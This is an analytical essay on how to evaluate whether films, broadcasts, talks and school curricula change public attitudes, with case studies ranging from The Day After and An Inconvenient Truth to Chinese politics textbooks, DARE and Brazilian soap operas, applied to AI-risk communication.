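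A student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed on Manifund to test the viewer-minutes formula. The plan was to spend $14,800 on eight watch parties of ten people each, recording what the viewers understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, using criteria checked by four experts. The results would show whether statistics that YouTube already provides, such as repeat views, correlate with understanding.

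If they did, funders would have a cheap substitute for testing every audience. But 80 people paid $40 an hour to attend a Berkeley watch party are likely to concentrate harder than people watching at home. The plan also has no comparison group watching something else, so it could show which videos people understand best but not how much anyone learned from them.

Channels could use their mailing lists to create a real control group. For example, 80,000 Hours could send its next video to a random half of its 500,000 subscribers and survey both halves a month later. The effect would be hard to detect because the email would prompt only some recipients to watch. If one recipient in 20 watches because of the email, and watching raises a person's estimate of the risk by 7 points, the average for that half rises by only 0.35 points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 28 points, detecting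 that difference reliably would take about 100,000 replies from each half.

Talks avoid most of this problem because nearly everyone who gets a seat will listen. When more people apply than the hall can hold, the organisers could draw lots for the seats and survey winners and losers a month later. If the Harvard rise of 6.4 points were real and 40% of it remained, as in the experiment with conversations about British politics, the gap would be about 2.6 points. Detecting it would take roughly 1,900 people in each group. An author on a speaking tour could reach that number in a dozen or so full halls.

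## Films and fiction, from nuclear war to AI

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and its survivors. About 100 million people watched, more than for any earlier television film, according to Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*. That is about ten times the views of AI in Context's most successful video, reached in a single evening. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, names the broadcast as an inspiration for *The AI Doc*, according to Netflix Junkie's *The Next ‘Social Dilemma’?*. Researchers surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast, so it is a good case for studying what a frightening film can do.

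### What The Day After changed

Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, expected the film to win people over, and they obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes a television advertisement that gave the number 800-NUCLEAR and offered callers a free kit with advice on writing to members of Congress. Conservatives also expected the film to change minds, and feared that it would frighten the public into supporting disarmament. Their attacks on it helped make the audience tens of millions larger than forecast.

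Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, ran random nationwide telephone surveys on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after. They found that it did not transform people's views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change was a rise in support for President Ronald Reagan, whose arms policy the freeze campaigners opposed. They called this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, because people often support their leader when they feel threatened.

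The surveys were only hours apart, so other news had little time to interfere. But straight after the film, ABC interviewed Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that this was why America kept its weapons. Some of Reagan's gain may be due to that interview. Support for the freeze also had little room to grow, since some polls in 1982 had already put it at around 80%. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, possibly part of the same research, in which support for the freeze did not change after the broadcast.

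Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), asked about more than policy and found larger effects. They questioned members of the same households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and reported a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war. People also became more pessimistic about surviving a nuclear war, less keen to survive one and less confident that their own political actions could help prevent one. Yet more of them, especially those who had watched, said they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities.

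Many of these changes appeared across the whole sample, not only among viewers. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity and controversy around the film added to its impact. This is plausible, because people who missed the film had almost certainly heard about the controversy. But other news from those weeks may also have contributed to the changes, such as the Soviet delegation's walkout from arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast.

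This makes it hard to measure the film's effect. Suppose concern rose by 10 points among viewers and 8 points among everyone else. Comparing the two groups would attribute only 2 points to the film. But if publicity about the film caused 6 points of the rise in both groups, the film and its publicity together raised viewers' concern by 8 points. The usual comparison between viewers and non-viewers can therefore underestimate the effect of a widely discussed film. It can also overestimate the effect, because people who choose to watch may already be paying more attention to the issue.

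The rise in people's intentions does not seem to have led to much action. Crossen and colleagues also looked at how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and concluded that the film had not mobilised a new movement. The telephone lines set up for distressed viewers received few calls. Overpeck argues that the film did draw many Americans into the debate, but accepts that campaigners were already active and that their activity can't simply be attributed to ABC.

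Some viewers interpreted the film to fit what they already believed. A news programme followed two families who disagreed about disarmament. Both thought the film opposed the government's policy of deterrence, but one family called it propaganda and the other welcomed it as a slap in the face for complacent people. Six months later, one American high-school student told the New York Times that nuclear weapons would be a major factor in their vote, partly because of the film. Another said friends had discussed the film for a few days and then grown bored.

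Polls over a longer period show no sign that the film made nuclear war seem more likely. Powell collected 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and calculated the average share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable. That share peaked at 40% in 1982, the year before the film, was 39% in 1983 and fell to 22.5% by 1991. The questions differed in wording and in the period they asked about, so the one-point drop between 1982 and 1983 means little. Yearly averages are also too coarse to detect a change that lasted a few weeks, but they make it unlikely that expectations of war rose by a large and lasting amount.

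Greater fear may not make people more politically active. Powell cites a 1986 study by Diamond and Bachman of American high-school seniors that distinguished worry about nuclear war from despair, the belief that it was likely and that humanity would probably not survive it. Worried students took more interest in government and politics, while despairing students took less. These are only correlations, and Schofield and Pavelchak found greater pessimism alongside stronger intentions to act. Even so, an evaluator of a film about extinction should measure worry and despair separately, because a single score for "concern" could hide a rise in hopelessness.

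### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, before it was broadcast. In that day's *Diary Entry* he wrote that it was "very effective" and "left me greatly depressed". According to The Open University's *'Can anybody hear us?'* (2023), he became much more conciliatory towards Moscow from that autumn, especially after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. On this basis, people sometimes credit the film with changing the course of the Cold War.

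The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but he did not conclude that his policy was wrong. In his memoirs, quoted by Overpeck, he recalled resolving "to do all we can to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. Two days after the broadcast, he said that people learned nothing new from the film and that his existing policy was meant to prevent such a war. Gizmodo argues that Reagan thought the film supported his tough approach to the Soviet Union. He still insisted on placing American missiles in Europe. He also ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, but he had announced it in March, months before he saw the film.

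Other events in 1983 could also have alarmed Reagan. On 1 September the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into restricted airspace, killing everyone on board. In early November the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for the start of a nuclear attack. Reagan saw the film between these two events, so the timing of his change in tone cannot show which of the three mattered most, or whether any did.

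Luc-André Brunet, a historian at The Open University, thinks it would be an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War, but he counts it as one of many factors behind what some historians call the "Reagan Reversal". Overpeck found no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Both could be right, since the film might have strengthened Reagan's dread of nuclear war without changing any decision that year. A record of Reagan or his advisers referring to the film while choosing between policies would be stronger evidence of its influence.

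Even if the film did influence Reagan, this would not show that mass broadcasting works. He reacted to it more than a month before the public saw it, so a private screening would have been enough.

### Offsets after An Inconvenient Truth

*The Al Gore Effect* (2011), by the economist Grant Jacobsen, used purchases rather than survey answers to study the response to *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary in which the former vice-president Al Gore warns about climate change. The purchases were of carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that reduce emissions, such as planting forests. The nonprofit Carbonfund supplied records of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008, with the date and the buyer's postcode (zip code). The film's distributor supplied a list of the 1,389 postcodes where cinemas had shown it.

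Jacobsen compared offset purchases in places within ten miles of one of these cinemas with purchases in places further away. The nearby places have more people and bought more offsets in every month, so Jacobsen tested whether the gap between the two groups widened when the film came out. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any lasting difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally, such as national news about the climate.

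The places near cinemas normally bought about 7.4 times as many offsets in total as the others. In June and July 2006, when the film was new, their purchases rose by 50% relative to the others, which raised the ratio to about 11. The film is the most likely cause, because the ratio was steady before it opened and returned to the same level by the third month. The main alternative explanation is that people near the cinemas may have reacted more strongly to something else that happened in those two months, such as other publicity for Gore's campaign.

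The 50% rise started from a low level. Across the whole period, people in areas near cinemas bought about 450 offsets a month from Carbonfund. A 50% rise for two months would be about 450 extra purchases, and probably fewer, because sales were still growing in 2006. The film took about $20 million at the box office in June and July. If a ticket cost $6.50, about three million people saw it in those months, and there was one extra purchase for roughly every 7,000 viewers. Viewers may also have bought offsets elsewhere or changed their behaviour in other ways, which would not appear in these records.

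The return to normal in the third month could have happened even if viewers stayed interested. Most offsets covered a full year, so someone who bought one in June had no reason to buy another in August, and by then few people were going to see the film. Jacobsen found little evidence that the gap widened again in June and July 2007, when the first offsets ran out. This is a better test of lasting interest, and it suggests that people who bought offsets because of the film did not keep buying them.

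Other research on the film had similar findings. The Conversation describes a study in which the film made viewers more willing to act, but a survey a month later found little change in their behaviour. The Conversation also reports that the public saw climate change as more urgent when the media mentioned the film more often. This is weaker evidence, because journalists may mention a climate film more when the public is already worried.

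Jacobsen's study cannot show whether the film persuaded anyone who had doubted climate change, because the people who saw it and then bought carbon offsets may already have been concerned. That would still be a success for a campaign that wants concerned people to act, but it would not mean that public opinion had changed.

### Killer robots and science-fiction fans

People had seen dangerous machines in films for decades before any sponsor paid for a documentary about AI risk. Supporters of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, have complained that campaigners exploit these films by calling the weapons "killer robots". In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe testing this complaint on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans.

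Carpenter and Young asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular titles, including several with killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered afterwards. The survey also tested whether people became more hostile to the weapons when they were called "killer robots".

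Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they were first reminded of the films. Carpenter and Young conclude that the public's opposition probably reflects real worries about the weapons, because few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words.

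The result for heavy viewers could be due to chance, since researchers who find no overall effect can often find one in some subgroup. Carpenter and Young also randomised only the reminder, not who had spent years watching science fiction, so they cannot show that the films made fans more hostile. The films may still have had an effect even though the reminder had none overall, because a viewer of *The Terminator* could have absorbed its lesson long before the survey.

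Fiction might also influence policy through campaigners rather than through the public. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading figures in the movement against autonomous weapons and observed its main events. Some of the movement's own material drew openly on films, such as "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", an item the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in 2014. Interviews and observation can show better than a public survey how campaigners use stories to recruit supporters or win journalists' attention, but they cannot show whether a treaty would have had less support without the stories.

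Pictures from films may matter more when a text tells people how to interpret them. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, the March 2020 survey experiment with hopeful and alarming sentences about AI, some of the 1,936 participants also saw pictures of virtual assistants, real robots or menacing film characters such as the Terminator. The pictures mattered only in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI was highest (2.70) among people who saw virtual assistants with the hopeful sentence and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the alarming one.

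That gap of about half a point is the largest between any two of the 16 groups, each of roughly 120 people. Even if neither words nor pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would typically differ by almost 0.3 points by chance. The pattern makes sense, but the gap probably exaggerates the effect. Looking at a picture of the Terminator is also very different from watching the film.

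### Why viewing habits are weak evidence

Many studies of science fiction only ask people what they watch and what they think. A link between the two does not show that watching changed anyone's mind. Suppose half of a population are technology enthusiasts. Of the enthusiasts, 60% watch science fiction regularly and 70% support AI. Of the rest, 20% watch it regularly and 40% support AI. If watching has no effect on anyone, 62.5% of regular viewers will still support AI, compared with 50% of everyone else. The gap exists because enthusiasts are more likely both to watch science fiction and to support AI.

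Researchers can adjust for enthusiasm if they measure it, but they cannot measure everything that leads people to choose a film. Worry about AI can also lead people to look for films about it, rather than the films causing the worry. People may misremember what they have watched.

Surveying the same people twice helps with some of these problems. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, resurveyed 1,205 of the March 2020 respondents later that year. They tested whether people who watched more science fiction at the start had changed their views of AI more by the second survey, after controlling for their first answers, age, education, politics and other characteristics.

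Overall, they had not. People who watched science fiction nearly every day and those who rarely watched it differed by about 0.06 points on the scale from 0 to 4, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. But the relationship varied with people's other habits. The table shows the support for AI that Brewer and colleagues' model predicts in the second survey.

| Other habit | Rarely watches science fiction | Watches it nearly every day |
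|---|---|---|
| Rarely follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows technology news nearly every day | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Rarely talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about technology nearly every day | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Science-fiction fans who followed the news were more favourable to AI, perhaps because news about AI was mostly positive in 2020 and encouraged them to think of friendly robots. Fans who often talked about technology were much less favourable. The table makes these differences look large because it compares people at the extremes. Other factors explained 48.5% of the variation in attitudes, and the combinations of habits together added less than one percentage point.

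The panel also covers only a few months. Any influence of films watched in childhood would already have been present in the first survey, and Brewer and colleagues would have removed it by adjusting for the first answer. Their result is evidence against a strong effect of watching more science fiction over a few months, but it provides little evidence about the effect of growing up with it.

Fiction gives people examples to think with. When the first survey asked people what came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction, and *The Terminator* was the most common example. Frequent viewers were more likely to mention science fiction but no more likely to describe AI as a danger, and people who mentioned it were no less supportive of AI. Only 56 of the 1,936 people mentioned the end of the world or an AI takeover. *The Terminator* had been famous for more than 35 years by then, which suggests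 that people can know a story about AI destroying humanity without treating it as a forecast.

### A robot film two weeks later

An experiment with a whole film avoids most of these problems because researchers choose at random who sees it. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 students *Robot and Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a science-fiction film of about the same length with no robots. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

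Students who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what care robots could do, by 1.00 point on a five-point scale at first and 0.97 two weeks later. The effect barely faded, whereas the effects of political persuasion usually fade quickly. However, the scale included statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and the students had just spent an hour and a half watching a robot do such chores. This may explain why the effect lasted, since remembering what happened in a film is easier than keeping a new opinion.

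The students' willingness to use such robots was only 0.16 points higher after the robot film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few students the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues nonetheless argue that the film increased willingness indirectly. In their account, it gave students a clearer idea of the robots, the clearer idea made robots seem to fit their own lives, and this made them more willing to use one. They multiplied the strength of the three links:

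1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30.

This indirect effect was statistically significant and much the same two weeks later. But random assignment supports a causal reading of only the first number, the film's effect on clarity. The other two are correlations between students' answers, which could arise because students who already liked robots found it easier to imagine living with one. Appel and colleagues suggest that understanding a technology better may also put some people off, which might explain why the total effect was smaller than the indirect one.

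They also expect that a film about a dangerous invention would have a less favourable effect. Their experiment therefore does not show that either hopeful or frightening films will change attitudes. It does suggest that a film can leave people with a lasting picture of an unfamiliar technology, which could matter for advanced AI because many people find it hard to imagine.

### The AI Doc and hopeful films

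Nobody appears to have published an audience study of *The AI Doc*, which reached Netflix in September 2026. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), the Center for Humane Technology says that hundreds of millions of people can now see the film, asks readers to share it with five others and hopes for a moment that "permanently changes AI's trajectory". The announcement does not report how many people have watched the film or what they thought of it.

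Critics and supporters of *The AI Doc* already disagree about what viewers learn from it. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) dismiss it as hype from people who either fear or celebrate AI too much, and say that another 2026 documentary, *Ghost in the Machine*, leaves viewers better informed. Emily Bender, a linguist, appears in both films. Researchers could test this claim by randomly assigning people to watch one of the films and then giving everyone the same test of knowledge about AI, preferably one that neither side wrote alone.

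Harris, of the Center for Humane Technology, has a more specific theory of how fear might help. In an October 2026 interview on the news programme Democracy Now!, he argued that the race to build AI will change once the fear that everyone will lose exceeds each competitor's fear of losing to a rival. But Americans who had just watched both superpowers lose in *The Day After* became more supportive of their own president. Viewers of a film about an AI race might similarly conclude that their country should win it. An evaluator should therefore ask about support for winning the race as well as for slowing it down.

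A before-and-after comparison of public opinion would not reveal the film's effect, because other events could also have changed opinion. Democracy Now! reported that AI-driven hacks and other incidents since the film's release had further alarmed people who study AI. Engagious's focus groups that summer, which did not see the film, also reacted strongly to one such incident.

The film's weeks in cinemas offer a better opportunity. Its distributor knows where it was showing, and campaign groups may know the postcodes of people who signed up or wrote to their representatives. Researchers could copy Jacobsen's method and check whether sign-ups rose more near those cinemas, a comparison that is no longer possible once the film can be streamed everywhere. Sign-ups are a better outcome to measure than electricity use, because few people join an AI campaign without some particular prompt. Jacobsen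 points out that if 2% of people in an area saw a film and each cut their electricity use by 10%, local use would fall by only 0.2%, too little to detect.

Audiences may not want the future that hopeful fiction shows. The Future Vision XPRIZE asks film-makers for optimistic visions of technology, but *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans which suggests that people do not find Silicon Valley's ideas of an AI utopia appealing. Following characters through a story is different from reading a description in a poll, so a good film might make the same future more attractive, but it might also make its drawbacks easier to see.

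The prize's organisers could test whether the winning film changes how people think about AI before releasing it. They could show it to one random group and an equally enjoyable film that doesn't feature AI to another, then ask both groups several months later what they expect from AI, what they want from it and which risks they think need attention. The question about risks matters because a film could make people feel better about AI by making them forget its dangers.

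## School curricula and broadcasts followed over years

Nobody has followed the audience of an AI course, film or campaign for decades, so evidence of what such programmes achieve over years has to come from other subjects. Researchers have studied Chinese politics textbooks, American lessons about drugs and Brazilian soap operas over such periods. None could randomise a whole country, and several instead relied on textbooks or television signals reaching some places before others.

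### How a staggered rollout provides a comparison

Suppose two provinces replace their politics textbook. One introduces the new book for students who enter high school in 2008, and the other for those who enter in 2009. Researchers later ask students from both provinces whether they trust local officials. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Year of entering high school | Early province | Late province |
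|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40% (old textbook) | 46% (old textbook) |
| 2007 | 41% (old textbook) | 47% (old textbook) |
| 2008 | 47% (new textbook) | 48% (old textbook) |
| 2009 | 48% (new textbook) | 54% (new textbook) |

The calculation is the difference-in-differences method that Jacobsen used for *An Inconvenient Truth*, and it takes four steps:

1. In the early province, trust rose from 41% among the last students with the old textbook to 47% among the first with the new one, a change of 6 points.
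2. In the late province, where both year groups used the old textbook, trust rose from 47% to 48%. That 1 point is an estimate of how much trust would have risen in the early province anyway.
3. The estimated effect of the textbook is (47 − 41) − (48 − 47) = 5 points.
4. As a check, the researchers look at the students who entered in 2006 and 2007, before either province switched. Trust rose by 1 point in both provinces, so they seem to have been changing at the same pace.

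Simpler comparisons would give the wrong answer. Among students who entered in 2008, trust was 1 point lower in the early province, so the new textbook would appear to have reduced trust. Comparing only the early province before and after the switch would overstate the effect at 6 points, because 1 of those points had nothing to do with the textbook.

When the late province switches in 2009, trust rises by 6 points there and by 1 point in the early province, so the estimated effect is again 5 points. This comparison is riskier because the early province already has the new textbook. If its teachers had become better at using the book and its effect had grown by 3 points that year, trust there would have risen by 4 points, and the estimate would have been 6 − 4 = 2. It is therefore safer to compare places a programme has just reached with places it has not reached yet.

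The method assumes that the two provinces would have changed by the same amount without the new textbook. Nobody can prove this, but a similar pace of change beforehand makes it more plausible.

### Politics textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high-school curriculum in different provinces in different years. The government openly intended it to shape students' ideology, with the Ministry of Education wanting it to give them "a correct worldview". In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues tested whether the politics course did so. In spring 2013 they surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, who came from 29 provinces and had entered high school between 2006 and 2009. Thirteen of the provinces switched textbooks during those years.

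They extended the two-province calculation to all the provinces and years at once:

attitude = province level + entry-year level + β × new curriculum + individual differences,

where "new curriculum" is 1 for students who had the new textbooks and 0 for the rest, and β is the effect.

Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more and thought bribery less common. They considered China more democratic, but were more sceptical of unrestrained democracy and free markets. Most of these effects were between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by Cohen's rule of thumb, but they were measured one to four years after the students had finished school. The effects were also similar across the year groups that had used the new textbooks, not limited to the most recent school leavers.

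Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopted a view because of the course, among those who would not otherwise have held it. The median across their questions was 8%, close to the one in ten assumed earlier in estimating how far school programmes could shift national opinion. But it took a three-year course ending in a university entrance exam to produce that effect.

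Other parts of the reform did not work as intended. Support for protecting the environment moved slightly, but not significantly, in the wrong direction. Neither students' sense of national identity nor their political activity changed significantly, although first-year students had had few chances to vote. Students did invest less in stocks and bonds, which fits their greater scepticism about markets.

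Students may have repeated what they thought the government wanted to hear. Cantoni and colleagues counter that answers about trust covered the full range from 1 to 5, and that trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change. Richer provinces tended to switch first, so the order was not random, but allowing for income made no difference to the results.

The main doubt is whether results from students at one of China's most selective universities apply to anyone else. The effects might be larger than elsewhere because these students had learned their textbooks unusually well, or smaller because they had a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government. Only 18.6% of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. When the researchers later recruited 347 non-respondents in the dormitories, the effects had the same direction as in the original survey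 for eight of 12 groups of questions and agreed closely on trust in officials.

The reform changed what students knew as well as what they thought. The word "election" appeared twice in the old textbooks and 120 times in the new ones, and students who used the new ones were more likely to know that elections for village heads existed. But the government measured success by whether students agreed with it, and a student who came to believe that bribery was rare did not necessarily have a more accurate picture of China.

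### Drug education in American schools

Drug Abuse Resistance Education (DARE) began in Los Angeles in 1983. Uniformed police officers taught children about drugs and how to resist pressure from their friends, usually in 17 weekly lessons. *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) reports that more than three-quarters of American school districts adopted it, that parents and teachers liked it, and that annual federal spending on it reached $750 million.

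Pan and Bai combined 20 evaluations that had a control group. The average effect was d = 0.05 on drug use and d = 0.10 on a mixture of attitudes, self-esteem and social skills. The table groups the evaluations by when pupils were last questioned and gives simple averages.

| Last follow-up | Effect on drug use (d) | Effect on attitudes and social skills (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lessons | 0.09 (5 studies) | 0.23 (4 studies) |
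| One year later | 0.06 (4 studies) | 0.07 (3 studies) |
| Two to ten years later | 0.02 (9 studies) | 0.02 (6 studies) |

Even the immediate effect on drug use depends heavily on one study with 28 pupils in its control group. Without that study, the average falls from 0.09 to 0.03. The immediate effect on attitudes looks more reliable, but it was close to zero in the studies with the longest follow-up. Each row contains different studies, so this difference doesn't prove that the effect fades. Pan and Bai also found that studies with stricter statistical methods reported smaller effects on attitudes.

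A trial in Lexington, Kentucky, avoids this problem because it followed the same pupils. In 1987 researchers randomly assigned 23 elementary schools to DARE and eight to a comparison group. According to CEBCP's *Individuals*, a summary by a research centre on crime policy, DARE pupils had better attitudes the following year and felt more able to resist pressure from friends, but used drugs, alcohol and cigarettes just as much. The gains in attitudes faded over the next four years. When Lynam, Milich and colleagues questioned 1,002 of the pupils again at age 20 for *Project DARE* (1999), they found few differences between the groups and none in favour of DARE.

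The main doubt about the trial is that the comparison schools taught their own lessons about drugs, so it can show that DARE was no better than ordinary drug education, but not that it was no better than no drug education. For anyone planning to evaluate AI lessons, the length of the follow-up matters more, because researchers who had stopped after a year would have reported an improvement in attitudes that did not last.

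DARE has since replaced its curriculum. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023), in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum*, found less drinking and vaping than expected among pupils who took the new version. The DARE organisation commissioned the evaluation, which had no real control group. Instead, an algorithm used data from 25 earlier studies to predict how similar pupils would have behaved without the lessons. Only 24% of the 6,122 pupils completed a usable follow-up survey, and most of the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic. The prediction, based on earlier surveys, could not account for ten-year-olds having fewer chances to drink while at home with their parents.

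Other school programmes against drugs have done little better over long periods. *Individual-, family- and school-based interventions to prevent multiple risk behaviours* pools trials that followed pupils for more than a year and finds no average benefit on alcohol or tobacco from lessons given to everyone. The results for cannabis suggest a benefit but are also compatible with none. One-off events have a particularly poor record. *The promise of long-term effectiveness of school-based smoking prevention programs* lists visiting speakers and poster competitions among the activities that do not work in the long term. It also describes a European contest in which classes promised not to smoke for six months for a chance to win prizes such as trips abroad. The contest's small immediate effects had disappeared in all three studies that checked 12 to 18 months later. A single afternoon talk on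 AI would probably have little effect on pupils a year later.

### Climate lessons: knowledge, attitudes and action

Climate change is more like advanced AI than drugs are, because it is a large, technical and politically disputed problem that no pupil can solve alone. *The effect of school science education on students' climate literacy* (Chen, Ren and Yang, 2026) combined 33 studies of climate teaching in science classes, covering 8,044 students. The studies were randomised experiments or looser comparisons.

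| Outcome | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval | Number of effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.08 | 0.71 to 1.45 | 46 |
| Attitudes | 0.88 | 0.17 to 1.60 | 11 |
| Action | 0.34 | −0.63 to 1.32 | 3 |

The results don't establish whether climate lessons change what pupils do as well as what they know. Researchers have rarely measured action, and with only three effect sizes, the true average could be a very large improvement or a substantial decline. Even the effect on attitudes might be small, since its interval starts at 0.17.

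The average for knowledge is even higher than the 0.89 that a similar meta-analysis found for AI lessons, and it may be inflated for some of the same reasons, such as tests that closely match the lessons. Chen, Ren and Yang urge caution because the results varied so much between studies. They also cite studies in which students learned more about the climate without becoming more concerned about it.

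These studies mostly measure the effect of a particular set of lessons, not the effect on a generation that grew up with them. One course they cite, for example, lasted 20 days. To find out whether climate teaching changes adults, researchers would have to find the pupils again years later, as the Lexington team did.

### Soap operas and family size in Brazil

The strongest evidence that a broadcast can change behaviour over decades comes from Brazil, where the television network Globo had a near-monopoly on producing soap operas, or novelas. In 115 novelas from 1965 to 1999, 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one, while Brazilian women were having almost six children on average in 1970.

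In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012) used census data and the gradual spread of Globo's signal to test whether the novelas affected how many children women had. Their 2008 working paper reports that the signal reached four of Brazil's 3,659 local areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. As in the textbook example, they compared the change in births in areas that had just received the signal with the change in areas still without it.

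Women who could receive Globo were 0.5 percentage points less likely to give birth in any given year, a reduction of 5%. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) quotes the published article as saying that an extra 1.6 years of schooling had about the same effect. Globo accounted for about 7% of the fall in Brazil's fertility, though in a simple before-and-after comparison it would have appeared responsible for the whole fall.

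The main doubt is that Globo reached the more developed parts of Brazil first, where families might have been shrinking faster anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues checked births in each area from ten years before the signal arrived to ten years after, and found that the decline attributed to Globo began only after the signal came. Governments had also handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, so the order in which areas got the signal is less likely to have followed trends in family size.

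It is harder to show that the novelas, rather than television in general, were responsible. La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, says entertainment can affect people by giving them information, by offering role models that change what they want, and by taking up their time. If time were the explanation, any popular channel should have had a similar effect, but the arrival of SBT, a rival network that showed imported programmes from Mexico and the United States, made no significant difference to births. Parents also noticed the characters. In areas with Globo, the 20 most popular baby names had a 33% chance of including the name of a main character from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it.

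The effect was strongest among poorer and less educated women. It was concentrated among women aged 25 to 44, with no significant effect on those under 25. The decline in Brazil came mostly from women having their last child earlier, and younger women had not yet reached that stage, so the age pattern is weaker evidence against the impressionable-years hypothesis than it seems. The census did not ask about attitudes, so nobody can tell whether women came to want smaller families or felt freer to have the small families they already wanted.

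### The dispute over 16 and Pregnant

*16 and Pregnant*, a reality series about pregnant teenagers and young mothers, began on the American channel MTV in June 2009. Kearney and Levine (2014), in *Media Influences on Social Outcomes*, estimated that it reduced births to teenagers by 4.3% over the next 18 months, which would be 24% of the national decline in that period.

The series began everywhere at once, so Kearney and Levine could not compare places that had it with places that did not yet have it. Instead, they compared births from 2005 to 2010 in local television markets where MTV had already been popular with births in markets where it had not. If the series reduced births, they should have fallen faster after June 2009 in markets with more MTV viewers.

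Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018), in *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, objected that births in the two kinds of market were already changing at different rates before the series began. In placebo tests, which repeat the analysis with a false starting date, they found an "effect" long before the series existed, when a sound method should have found none. They suggested that the recession had affected births differently among black, Hispanic and white teenagers, whose numbers also varied with MTV's popularity.

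Kearney and Levine (2018) stood by their conclusion in their reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*. They pointed out that births to white teenagers, who accounted for much of the effect, had been moving in parallel in the two kinds of market. They also argued that some of their critics' extra adjustments left too little variation to detect any effect. Their own placebo test, which used a false start date in early 2008, gave a non-significant estimate of −1.3, compared with −3.6 for the real date.

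That test offers limited reassurance because its margin of error, about ±3.3, is too wide to rule out a false effect as large as the actual estimate. Kearney and Levine also concede that the two kinds of market appear not to have moved in parallel between 2000 and 2005, and that their results would be stronger if they passed every reasonable test.

The two teams also disagree about how the series might have reduced births. Kearney and Levine found more searches and tweets about contraception when it was on, including tweets from viewers who said it made them want to take birth control. Jaeger, Kaestner and Joyce (2019), in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found no such link, or a negative one, once they included periods without new episodes. The series may have reduced births, but the evidence is too disputed for a sponsor to rely on the 4.3% figure.

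### A radio drama in Rwanda

Random assignment avoids this kind of dispute. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck used it to test a radio soap opera in Rwanda that promoted tolerance between groups after the genocide. The soap opera changed listeners' ideas of what others considered normal or acceptable more than it changed their own beliefs.

An evaluator who asked only about personal beliefs would have missed most of that effect. Evaluators of a broadcast about AI could usefully ask people both whether they worry about losing control of AI and whether they think most people they know do. Someone who already worries may be more willing to say so after learning that others worry too.

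### What the successes have in common

The Chinese textbooks and the Brazilian novelas reached people for years. Students took the politics course throughout high school, and the evening novela was a national habit that still drew 60 to 80 million viewers when La Ferrara and colleagues wrote. Both were also unusually dominant. The textbooks prepared students for an exam that helped decide their university, and Globo had little competition in making novelas. Neither met much organised resistance. The novelas hardly mentioned family planning, so they gave opponents no argument to answer. In Brazil the outcome was also a concrete decision people made at home, whether to have another child.

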